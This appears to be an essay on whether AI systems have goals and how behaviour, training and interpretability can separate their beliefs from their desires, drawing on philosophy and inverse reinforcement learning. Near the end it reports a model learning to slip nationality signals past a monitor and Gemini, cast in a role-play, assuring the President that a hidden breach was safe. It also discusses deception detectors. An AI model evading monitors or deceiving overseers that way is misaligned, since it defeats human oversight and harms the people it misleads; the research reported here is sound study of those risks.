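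The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that such a program is obviously mindless. He supposes that cognitive scientists have written a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could in principle work out all the program's replies in advance and replace it with a table of them, without anyone having thought them up. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the table with them, because the table is an optimised version of the same program with a shorter lifespan. He thinks people miss this because they compare a person with the trivial program that looks up the replies, when they should consider the table as a whole. His argument shows only that the table cannot be dismissed out of hand, which is all he claims. A critic could still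 say that any weighing of options happened while the procedure was filling in the table, and that the table merely stores the results.

Dennett's own test for real patterns seems to count in the machine's favour, since "it replies as Aunt Bertha would" is vastly shorter than a list of 10^1500 conversations. An interpretationist must therefore accept that the machine has goals or add a further condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *AI Wellbeing* that a system has mental states only if one can explain its behaviour without appealing to someone else's thoughts about that same behaviour. A marionette fails this condition because, although it can move as if it had beliefs and desires, explaining each movement requires appealing to the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. The condition also excludes Block's machine, whose programmers thought of every reply, but not McDermott's.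 An interpretationist who accepts it must know where a system's behaviour comes from, but still need not know what its inner states represent.

### Inner states that represent the world

Representationalists hold that a system has goals only if it has the right inner states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote three conditions from Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs and desires can be true or false (or satisfied or unsatisfied), have causal powers, and mostly fit the generalisations of everyday psychology. One such generalisation is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

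Goldstein and Levinstein examined whether language models meet the conditions that leading theories set for representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board to it. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves, which raises the question of whether it keeps track of the pieces.

Informational theories require an inner state to carry information about the world. In Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that a board square is black only if, given that state, the square is certain to be black. Looser versions require only that the state make this more probable. Researchers can test for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read it from a model's internal activations. In Othello-GPT, probes identified whether each of the 64 squares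 was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, which satisfies the looser versions.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, because the activations might record only the list of moves and the probe itself might work out the board from that list. Causal theories therefore require the state to affect behaviour. The researchers changed the activations that seemed to represent a square and left the moves the same. Othello-GPT then produced moves that suited the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. This is strong evidence that the model relies on a representation of the board.

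Structural theories require relations between inner states to mirror relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, small grids containing a single 1 among zeros, with examples of how to name the 1's position. Given only northerly and easterly examples, the model could also name southerly and westerly positions. Given examples of numerical codes for reds, it could also work out the codes for blues. Structure alone does not determine what a state represents, because different things can share the same structure. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat matching structure as one condition among several.

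Teleological theories explain what a state represents by what the state is for. A toad has visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies. Training similarly preserves settings that reduce a language model's prediction errors. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the settings in the direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference does not matter, since both processes select states for what they do. Critics object that training selects only for predicting words. But representing the world may help a model predict words, so training could select for such representations too.

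The evidence that language models meet Fodor's requirement, that inner states follow everyday patterns of reasoning, is weaker. Some researchers think Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of separate rules of thumb. Models that have learned that A is B may fail to conclude that B is A. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representations may still exist in such cases but be very complex and dependent on context. They conclude that language models represent the world.

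More recent interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, has moved from single representations to whole chains of processing. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work from 2025 that traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, takes to produce an answer. When it wrote poetry, features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line ending in that word. This is closer to a goal than anything in Othello-GPT, because the model represents a word it has not yet written and chooses the earlier words to reach it, although the aim lasts for only a line.

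Researchers have also developed "activation oracles", language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. These have detected misalignment introduced by additional training. An oracle's answer is the output of a language model and could be wrong, so a researcher would still need to test it by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changed as expected.

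In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious target, a "thought logging" system that would use facts about an AI system's algorithm, and perhaps its environment, to list its beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time. An extended version could also record the mechanism behind each attitude. Nobody can produce such a log for a person except piecemeal, mostly from behaviour. A thought log would not settle the dispute between interpretationists and representationalists, because its designers would first have to decide what makes something a desire.

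### From representing to wanting

A system can represent its situation without wanting anything. Othello-GPT represents the board, but its training didn't reward winning, and it shows no preference about who wins. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also ask whether language models have stable dispositions to act, which they think both interpretationists and representationalists require.

They do not think it matters that a language model produces only text. A person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires, and some models control robot arms. They find suggestive evidence in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT running GPT-3 made higher offers if it had previously responded to offers. This might show that it had learned to consider the other player, or only that earlier text influences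 later text.

Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a large task into steps, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that they want to meet the user's specification and have beliefs about the state of the code. Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution: the user supplies the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training and instructions may leave the agent with a patchwork of competing tendencies. The source of the goal seems the least important, since an employee can sincerely pursue a goal that a manager has set. The lack of memory depends on the design, and some agents keep records between tasks. The possible patchwork is a more serious problem, because there may then be no single goal that explains the agent's behaviour.

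Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to language models. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. This makes it harder for interpretationists to find a goal that the behaviour serves. Representationalists have to decide whether an inner state that guides behaviour only under some wordings can count as a belief or a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open, but expect it to become easier for representationalists to resolve because researchers have complete access to a model's internal workings.

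### The model, the character or the conversation

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should think of chatbots as role-playing. A model trained on the writing of many people can continue a conversation as many different characters. On this view, if it says as one of them that it wants to be free, the desire belongs to the character, just as the desire for the Scottish throne belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor who plays him. The view explains why a new prompt can change a model's behaviour so much, since the prompt may call for a different character.

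But an actor has reasons for taking the part, so the model may also have a goal of its own. The philosopher Keith Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, argues that its only goal is to play the "chat game", in which the player responds to text in ways that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, where his bride was that day, and which town a fan should visit to see where the wedding took place. ChatGPT consistently relied on Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and Frankish thinks one could have predicted its answers only by ascribing to it the belief that Balzac was married there. By the same reasoning, it has millions of other beliefs. But it has no needs that informing or advising anyone would serve, so Frankish doesn't ascribe to it a desire to do either. He calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively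 bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but hardly any desires.

Frankish uses Dennett's intentional stance, so his conclusion does not rest on the view that goals require special inner states. He is less generous to language models than Lederman and Mahowald, who allow that interpretationists can ascribe to a model the intention to refer to something. His argument is weaker for agents than for chatbots. He interprets language models, but not people, as merely playing the chat game, because what people say is connected to a great deal of non-linguistic behaviour. A coding agent that says it will fix a bug and then edits the file has some behaviour of this kind.

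The character a chatbot plays might also have goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who decides what happens next by working out what each character would do, given that character's beliefs and desires. Many theories seem to imply that such characters really have beliefs and desires. The marionette condition avoids this result because the novelist's thoughts about each of the character's actions explain that action. The condition would exclude a chatbot's character only if the model had thoughts about what the character does. Someone who believes that a chatbot is only a character, with no mind behind it, therefore needs another reason to deny that the character has goals.

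A third candidate is the individual conversation. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users interact with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies these with virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not with the abstract model or the hardware. The hardware is an unlikely candidate because, as he explains in the podcast *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?*, today's models run on distributed cloud infrastructure. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this account describes the mechanics of the interaction but leaves the question of whether the entity has experiences largely unaddressed.

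The choice between these candidates affects what an observer can predict. Suppose a model plays chess in one conversation and writes poetry in another. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent, one of which wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. If so, a developer who discovers a harmful goal in one conversation has learned little about the others. Alternatively, a single goal such as pleasing the user may explain both, and should then shape the model's behaviour in untested conversations too. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a model with such a goal might say things it does not believe, so changeable answers could be evidence that it is lying rather than that it lacks beliefs.

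### Whether ascribed desires matter morally

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems already have desires according to most theories, and may therefore have welfare. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village whose residents are language model agents. Each agent has a written description of its goals and a file of memories, which the underlying model uses to plan the agent's day. One agent's description included the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans.

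| Theory | What a desire requires | Whether the party planner qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional theory | A disposition to act in ways that would bring the thing about if the agent's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as rational given the desire | Yes |
| Representationalism | An inner state that represents the thing and helps to cause behaviour | Yes, because its goals are English sentences that shape its plans |
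| Hedonic theory | A disposition to feel pleasure when the thing seems to have come about | Apparently not, if it cannot be conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that desires have in the scientific theory of the human mind | Perhaps not |

Theories that tie welfare to getting what one wants imply that the party planner would be better off if its party succeeded. But some desires seem irrelevant to welfare. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that made him turn on every radio he saw, although he got nothing out of it. Chris Heathwood therefore distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks only genuine attraction contributes to welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it reasoned its way to the action from its basic goals, which would exclude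 habits but include the party planner's actions.

Many people would reply that nothing can be good or bad for a being that is not conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that someone's life can improve during dreamless sleep if something they want happens. They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and then gains a single constant experience of a white visual field. It seems odd that this should make its satisfied desires count. The example is effective against the view that any experience is enough, but less effective against the view that desires matter only when the one who has them can feel something about what they want.

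A desire ascribed only because it helps with prediction seems too weak a basis for a moral claim. Dennett would ascribe something like a desire to a thermostat, but nobody is obliged to satisfy it. And if two observers can predict a system equally well by ascribing different desires, as Dennett allowed, there may be no fact about which outcome is better for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves call Microsoft's beliefs and desires a useful fiction and deny that the company has them in the sense that matters for welfare, so their account also requires more than usefulness.

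In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Francis Rhys Ward holds that an AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. He treats this as equivalent to the system adapting robustly across many environments to achieve coherent goals. But agency is only one of three conditions he considers necessary for being a person, along with self-awareness and theory of mind, which involves having beliefs about others' beliefs. Self-awareness includes being able to reflect on one's own goals and change them, and Ward knew of no tests of this in AI systems. He found the evidence on personhood inconclusive overall, but warned that if AI systems are persons, trying to control them may be ethically untenable.

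In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List treats the usefulness of the intentional stance as evidence about the system itself, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. He thinks a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, can choose between alternatives, and controls its actions through states such as beliefs and goals. Control requires that the system would not have acted as it did without the relevant state, and that it would act the same way in similar circumstances with that state. List thinks an AI system could meet these conditions even if its hardware were deterministic, because choice and control belong to the whole system, described at a higher level than its hardware.

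List's approach lets us accept that Block's machine behaves like an agent and still conclude from its workings that it is not one. Its conversation is evidence that it wants the nephew to visit, but an engineer who opened it would find no single state corresponding to that desire. To change what it seemed to want, the engineer would have to rewrite a vast number of replies one by one.

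## Whether behaviour can separate what a system wants from what it believes

Anyone who explains a system's behaviour by a belief and a desire has to infer both from the same evidence. Bennett (1991) states in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can tell what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. If an animal screams at an eagle, one could say that it wants to eat the eagle and thinks that screaming will make the bird drop dead. This explanation is absurd but fits the scream perfectly, and Bennett wanted a principled reason to reject it. Without one, an observer cannot tell whether a system has misread its situation, chosen badly or pursued an unexpected goal.

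### One trip, two explanations

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's dock is in the kitchen, and the robot drives to the kitchen and not to the study. The obvious explanation is that it wants to dock and correctly believes that the dock is in the kitchen. But it might instead want to avoid the dock and wrongly believe that the dock is in the study. Leaving out the cost of the trip, the two explanations compare as follows:

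| | Seeks the dock, true belief | Avoids the dock, false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Value of reaching the dock | 10 | −10 |
| Probability it gives to the kitchen | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected value of the kitchen | 9 | −1 |
| Expected value of the study | 1 | −9 |
| Advantage of the kitchen | 8 | 8 |

If u is the value of reaching the dock and p is the probability that it is in the kitchen, the kitchen's advantage is u(2p − 1). Reversing the sign of u and replacing p with 1 − p leaves this unchanged. Counting mistakes doesn't distinguish the two robots either. In the model policies that MacDermott and colleagues use, the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in value between the options, so both robots would go to the wrong room equally often.

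Bennett thinks two constraints guard against such explanations. First, an animal's beliefs have to fit its surroundings, given what its senses can detect. A robot with a working camera that passed the dock this morning is unlikely to think the dock is somewhere else. Second, an animal's basic desires stay fairly constant, except when its condition changes in ways we can discover, such as after a large meal. If the robot reaches the kitchen, sees the dock and plugs itself in, someone who thinks it was avoiding the dock has to suppose that its desire suddenly reversed. Bennett argues that an animal whose basic desires kept changing without any outward sign would be unpredictable, and that evolution has produced no such animals. We can't apply either constraint from a single trip alone, because the first requires knowing what the robot can sense, and the second requires watching it for longer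 and assuming that its desires are stable.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer a system's reward function, a utility function that gives a number to each situation, from what the system does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 exactly which reward functions make a policy the best possible one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition, which must hold for every action a:

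(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each situation, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. P_π contains the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one under the system's policy, and P_a contains the same probabilities if the system takes action a. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total reward from each situation onwards if the system follows its policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's next action to be at least as good as any other.

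If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for every policy. A system that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so whatever it does is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule out a zero reward. But if goals have to predict behaviour, a zero reward is a worse explanation than an ordinary goal, and it scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

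Another ambiguity is harmless because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change what a system should do.

The more serious ambiguity arises when two really different goals lead to the same behaviour. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. An observer cannot tell which is true from the agent's behaviour in that maze.

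### Planners and rewards

Ng and Russell's result assumes that the system chooses optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, a procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases, memory lapses and false beliefs, so it covers failures of both identification and evaluation. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's complete policy π and only has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

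Any reward function will do, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless. For a robot that always drives to its dock, at least three quite different pairs work:

| System | Reward for driving towards the dock | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1, with 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser of the opposite goal | −1, with 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
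| Fixed habit | 0, like everything else | Drives to the dock whatever the rewards are |

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, because the planner-reward pairs in the table are about as simple as any pair that fits. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to that program, to apply the planner to the reward, produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions also turn the policy into each of the pairs in the table, so these pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.

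The pair that people would recognise as correct is probably more complex, because it has to specify exactly how irrational the person is. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people are willing to pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include that difference and many more like it. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this greater complexity as a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure of attempts to find a simple theory of human irrationality. They do prove that reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner undo the reversal adds almost no complexity, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

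The proof depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

The perfect minimiser also resembles many ordinary programs. Engineers often write programs that minimise a penalty, and nobody thinks these programs are trying to fail. For Dennett, the maximiser and the minimiser would have the same goal, since both descriptions lead to the same predictions. A representationalist could insist that they differ if one contains a state that represents the dock as good and the other contains a state that represents it as bad.

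Dennett's assumption of rationality also rules out the fixed habit, but it allows the maximiser whose only reward is for doing whatever it does. His example of a lectern that wants to stay where it is describes such a system. Dennett avoids these cases partly by starting with desires a system can be expected to have, such as a desire for food. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points "normative assumptions". These are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational.

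### Predicting a system in a new setting

An observer who knows a system's goal may still not know everything it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far a system's behaviour in its training environment determines what it will do elsewhere. They assume that the system maximises expected utility, that the observer can see the utility it maximises, and that the system has learned exactly what its actions do in the training environment.

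In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone to that level. The training data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment at the new level, so the AI could have learned either of two models of the world:

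| | A works for | B works for | What the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 20% | A |
| Second model | 40% | 80% | B |

Both models fit everything that happened in training, so an observer who had watched the AI treat every patient correctly still could not predict its choice for the new ones.

Bellot and colleagues find that an observer can rule out a treatment only if the other is better even in its own worst case. Neither treatment meets that condition here. In the worst case for treatment A, it helps none of the unobserved 60% and treatment B helps all of them, so A's advantage is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for B, its advantage is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. If 90% of the training patients had been at the new level, with the same success rates among them, A's worst case would have been 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, and the AI would certainly not have chosen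 B. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new conditions were common in training.

Observing the system in several environments where it has learned the effects of its actions narrows the range further. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any choice, however much past data there is. The same holds if the AI has adopted its own goal and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the intended one. If the observer knows that the AI counts as successes at least 90% of the patients the treatment really helped, the worst cases are −0.64 for A and −0.82 for B. These bounds are slightly wider than before but tighter than the −1 that follows from knowing nothing.

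They prove a similar limit for fairness. On one common definition, a decision is fair if the person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with the system believing its decisions are fair in this sense, so behaviour alone can never show that it meant to be unfair.

### Whether the missing assumption is arbitrary

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer needs some assumption from outside the behaviour. Abel and colleagues go further and argue that the choice of assumption is arbitrary. They think agency depends on a "reference frame", which settles the system's boundary, which variables determine whether the system is the source of its own actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and what counts as adapting. For instance, whether a stick is part of the person holding it may depend on what the person is doing. Without some standard for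 meaningful goals, one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument shows that behaviour doesn't determine the frame, but something else still could. For example, knowing that a manufacturer built a vacuum cleaner to recharge itself gives us a reason, independent of its behaviour, to treat docking as its goal. Abel and colleagues also suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain, which would bring their view close to Dennett's.

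### Ways to tell beliefs and desires apart

The simplest remedy is to watch the system in different environments. Bennett imagines an animal that gives a particular call whenever it sees a dark patch in a clear sky. The call may be a reflex, or the animal may think that a predator is near and want to warn its group. If it also makes the same call in response to certain smells, rustles and dozens of other signs that have nothing in common except being evidence of a predator, the best single explanation is that it thinks a predator is near.

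Amin and Singh show that this method could measure an agent's goals to any chosen accuracy if the experimenter could redesign the environment at will. The experimenter first finds the situations the agent likes best and least by making it choose between pairs, then offers it a choice between each remaining situation and a gamble on the best or the worst. If a robot is indifferent between staying in the hall and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome, the hall is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round halves the remaining uncertainty about every situation at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the acceptable error. Real experimenters have less freedom, but even moving the walls of a maze can help. In simulated mazes where one square was worth 10 points and five others were worth 1, the largest error was more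 than 5 points for the best method that used a single maze.

Later work relaxed some of the conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if an agent chooses somewhat randomly, an observer can recover its rewards up to a constant by watching it in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors γ. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a test of whether the environments in a set differ enough for this.

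These results recover the goal by assuming that the agent chooses optimally, or with a known kind of randomness, and that the experimenter knows how the agent believes its environment works. If a robot wants to avoid its dock but always believes the dock is in the wrong one of two rooms, it will go to the room with the dock every time. Moving the dock between the rooms will therefore not reveal that the robot wants to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise argue that watching irrational agents perform more tasks does not necessarily reveal what they want.

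An experimenter can instead change only the belief or only the desire, as psychologists do when they make a rat's food unpleasant. Suppose the experimenter convinces the robot that its dock is now in the study. A robot that wants to dock will go to the study, and one that wants to avoid the dock will go to the kitchen. The experimenter can then tell which desire the robot has, but only if the intervention changed the robot's belief and nothing else.

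With language models, that is hard to ensure. Developers can train a model on invented documents describing a world in which some claim is true, hoping it will come to believe the claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that this sometimes fails, particularly when the claim is implausible. To check whether the training worked, researchers also have to use the same methods they would use for any other belief, so the technique does not avoid the original problem.

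Knowing how a system was trained gives an observer reason to expect some goals more than others, as knowing about evolution does for animals. But training may have instilled a goal that was only correlated with reward. "Reduce the training error" is a poor guess at what a language model wants, for the same reason that "spread my genes" is a poor guess at what a dog wants.

We may know why training produced a behaviour without knowing what beliefs or goals lie behind it. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have planned to get information past the monitor or simply acquired a habit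 of being harsher about some applicants, and the reward was the same in either case.

Looking inside a system provides evidence that its policy does not contain, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem no longer applies directly. Arghal and colleagues do this to judge an agent's moves against its own picture of its surroundings as well as the actual surroundings. If we could read the robot's map and found the dock marked in the kitchen, we would know that the robot was not avoiding the dock by mistake.

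This assumes that the system stores its beliefs in a consistent form that researchers can find. A chess program may often attack one piece by moving another out of the way without having any internal feature for that tactic, because its search produces each such move separately. Probing also risks circularity, because researchers who want to train a probe to detect what a model believes need examples in which they already know what it believes. Such examples are easiest to get for plain facts, such as the location of a dock, and much harder to get for intentions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception.

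### Why language models are harder than dogs

People can infer a dog's beliefs from its behaviour because they already know roughly what it wants. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most of what animals want. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so the observer faces the problem that Bennett's protections were supposed to prevent.

Those protections are also weaker for language models. Bennett relied on beliefs being tied to an animal's surroundings, but a model's surroundings consist largely of text, which it may treat as information, as an instruction or as a story. In one test, a prompt cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent guarding documents and gave it a reason to hide a security breach from the President. When the President asked, the model assured him that everything was safe. It also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might,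 so it is unclear whether it was lying or writing fiction. In prompts of this type, the model nearly always dropped the character when a user told it to stop role-playing.

When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it was very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* concludes that the first wording had probably changed what the model believed about itself. One prompt can therefore change a model's beliefs while a similar one changes only the role it is playing, and an experimenter who mistakes one effect for the other will misread the result.

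Bennett also relied on basic desires staying constant, since evolution has eliminated animals whose desires do not. That argument does not apply to a model that can take on a new character with each prompt. Chatbots also take few actions that can be compared with their words. If a man says he has no key and then unlocks the door, his action shows that he has one. When a chatbot makes two contradictory statements, both are only text, and no action shows which to believe. Agents that edit files or run programs provide better evidence, because what they do can conflict with what they say.

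Language models are in some respects easier to study than dogs. Researchers can record every word a model receives, return the model to exactly the same state and change one sentence to see how its behaviour differs. But they still have to decide whether the new sentence changed the model's beliefs, its desires or the role it is playing.

### Whether there are two parts to separate

The attempts so far to separate a system's beliefs from its desires assume that it has both. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question that assumption in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. Standard reinforcement learning uses a description of the possible situations and a separate reward function that evaluates them. The paper proposes that in people and animals the two arise together from the agent's goal.

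Someone who wants to cross a busy road notices the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone on the same pavement who wants a taxi notices which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. According to Amir and colleagues, each person's goal determines which differences their picture of the street contains, rather than being added to a picture that was already complete and neutral. They draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group different objects as cups because they can all be used for drinking, not because they share some underlying nature.

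They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form a single "telic state". If someone only wants to reach the park, all six routes there belong to the same state. If they also want a coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form one state and those that don't form another. Adding the second goal changes how the routes are grouped as well as how they are valued.

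If this is right, an experimenter may be unable to change a system's desires without also changing its beliefs. Suppose an engineer gives the vacuum cleaner a battery that never runs out. The robot might stop wanting its dock and also stop distinguishing the dock's room from the others. A probe would then find no belief about the dock's location. A researcher might attribute this to a failure of identification, when the robot had only stopped needing the information. Testing a system's grasp of its situation with distinctions that matter only to the researcher would also be unfair.

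The evidence for the proposal comes mainly from brains. Some cells that map an animal's surroundings adjust to its current goal, and some regions of the prefrontal cortex seem to carry information about value and task structure together. Amir and colleagues describe their own predictions about the brain as speculative. Their claim also applies less clearly to systems whose designers specify the two parts separately, such as a chess program that receives the position of the pieces as its description and a win as its reward. Nobody programs such a division into a language model, so researchers would have to find out whether it has one.

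Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a model of its environment, which predicts what it will observe if it acts in a certain way. They acknowledge that this model may be wrong, so even in their framework, goals do not determine everything. Wanting coffee explains why someone divides the routes by whether they pass the café, but a person who sets out believing that the café is open when it has closed down is still mistaken.

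## Systems that misread the situation but choose well by their own picture

Someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed down still wants a coffee. In the same way, a robot vacuum cleaner that looks for its dock in the wrong room still seems to have the goal of docking, although it has misidentified the dock's location. But an observer could excuse any failure to reach a supposed goal by saying that the system had a false belief. This explanation is credible only if there is evidence of the false belief apart from the failure itself.

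### The man who drinks petrol

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams considers a man who wants gin and mistakes petrol for it. It sounds odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. But if he drinks it, his desire for gin and his belief about the bottle explain why, just as they would if the bottle contained gin. Williams writes that the difference between true and false beliefs "cannot alter the form of the explanation", but he still concludes that the man has no reason to drink the petrol.

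If ascribing a goal is a way of explaining behaviour, the man still has his goal despite his mistake. Williams also distinguishes the man's desire to drink gin from his desire to drink what is in the bottle. Only the second depends on his false belief. This suggests testing what he wants by telling him that the bottle contains petrol. If he puts it down and looks for gin elsewhere, he was after gin. If he believes the warning and drinks anyway, he wanted something else or chose badly.

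The belief criterion leads to the opposite verdict on an agent that keeps making the same mistake despite repeated experience, such as a chick that keeps running towards a food bowl that moves away from it. Williams's man is an easier case, because one mouthful would show him his mistake.

### The wasp in the sugar trap

A wasp flies into a trap that contains sugar water and cannot get out. There is good reason to think that wasps do not want to be trapped, but in *Goal-directedness*, Morgan Rogers points out that "it wants to be in the trap" predicts this outcome better than "it wants to collect sugar". An observer who scores a goal only by how well the system achieves it can make this kind of mistake, for example by concluding that a poor chess player who usually loses is trying to lose.

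Rogers's solution is to explain an agent's behaviour by both its goal and its constraints. The agent may reason imperfectly, like a chess program that can search only a few moves ahead. It may lack information, like a player who cannot see the other players' dice. Or it may have false beliefs about how the world works.

Rogers represents false beliefs with two models of the world. The "base model" is the observer's own, in which wasps almost never escape from traps. The "explainer model" is the one the observer ascribes to the wasp, in which escape is fairly likely. If the explainer model were true, a wasp that wants to carry food back to its nest would be sensible to fly into the trap.

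In another of his examples, eating a poisonous berry is worth −100 to an animal and eating a sweet one is worth 2, but the animal cannot tell them apart. An observer who can tell them apart sees the animal pass up the best food available. The animal, however, can only judge the average berry. If 2% of the berries are poisonous, that average is 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 2 = −0.04, so the animal evaluates its options correctly when it avoids them all, even though it fails to identify the sweet ones.

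### How false beliefs can rescue any goal

Rogers also imagines a weak chess program, Shallow Green, that treats its two knights as different pieces. It has stored a way to win from a certain position, but does not recognise the position when the other knight is on the board, and may lose. An observer could say that the program wants to win at chess and has a false belief about knights. After watching many games, the observer might instead decide that the program is playing expertly at a slightly different game, in which the two knights are different pieces.

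Following a suggestion by Adam Shimi, Rogers conjectures that an observer can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of a simple goal by ascribing complicated enough false beliefs to the agent. He thinks the observer could instead complicate the goal, the limits on the agent's knowledge or the faults in its reasoning. Rohin Shah has proved the claim about goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann's work on the trade-off between planners and rewards largely covers the claim about reasoning. The claims about false beliefs and limited knowledge remain unproved.

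Suppose a robot circles a table twice and stops by the stairs. Someone determined to hold that it wants to reach its dock could say that it thought the dock was under the table, then thought the dock had moved, and finally thought the dock was on the stairs. Each new belief accounts for one more movement, so the explanation is as long as a list of the movements. Rogers therefore counts the complexity of the false beliefs against an explanation. The wasp's behavior can be explained by a single false belief, which also explains the behavior of every other wasp in such a trap.

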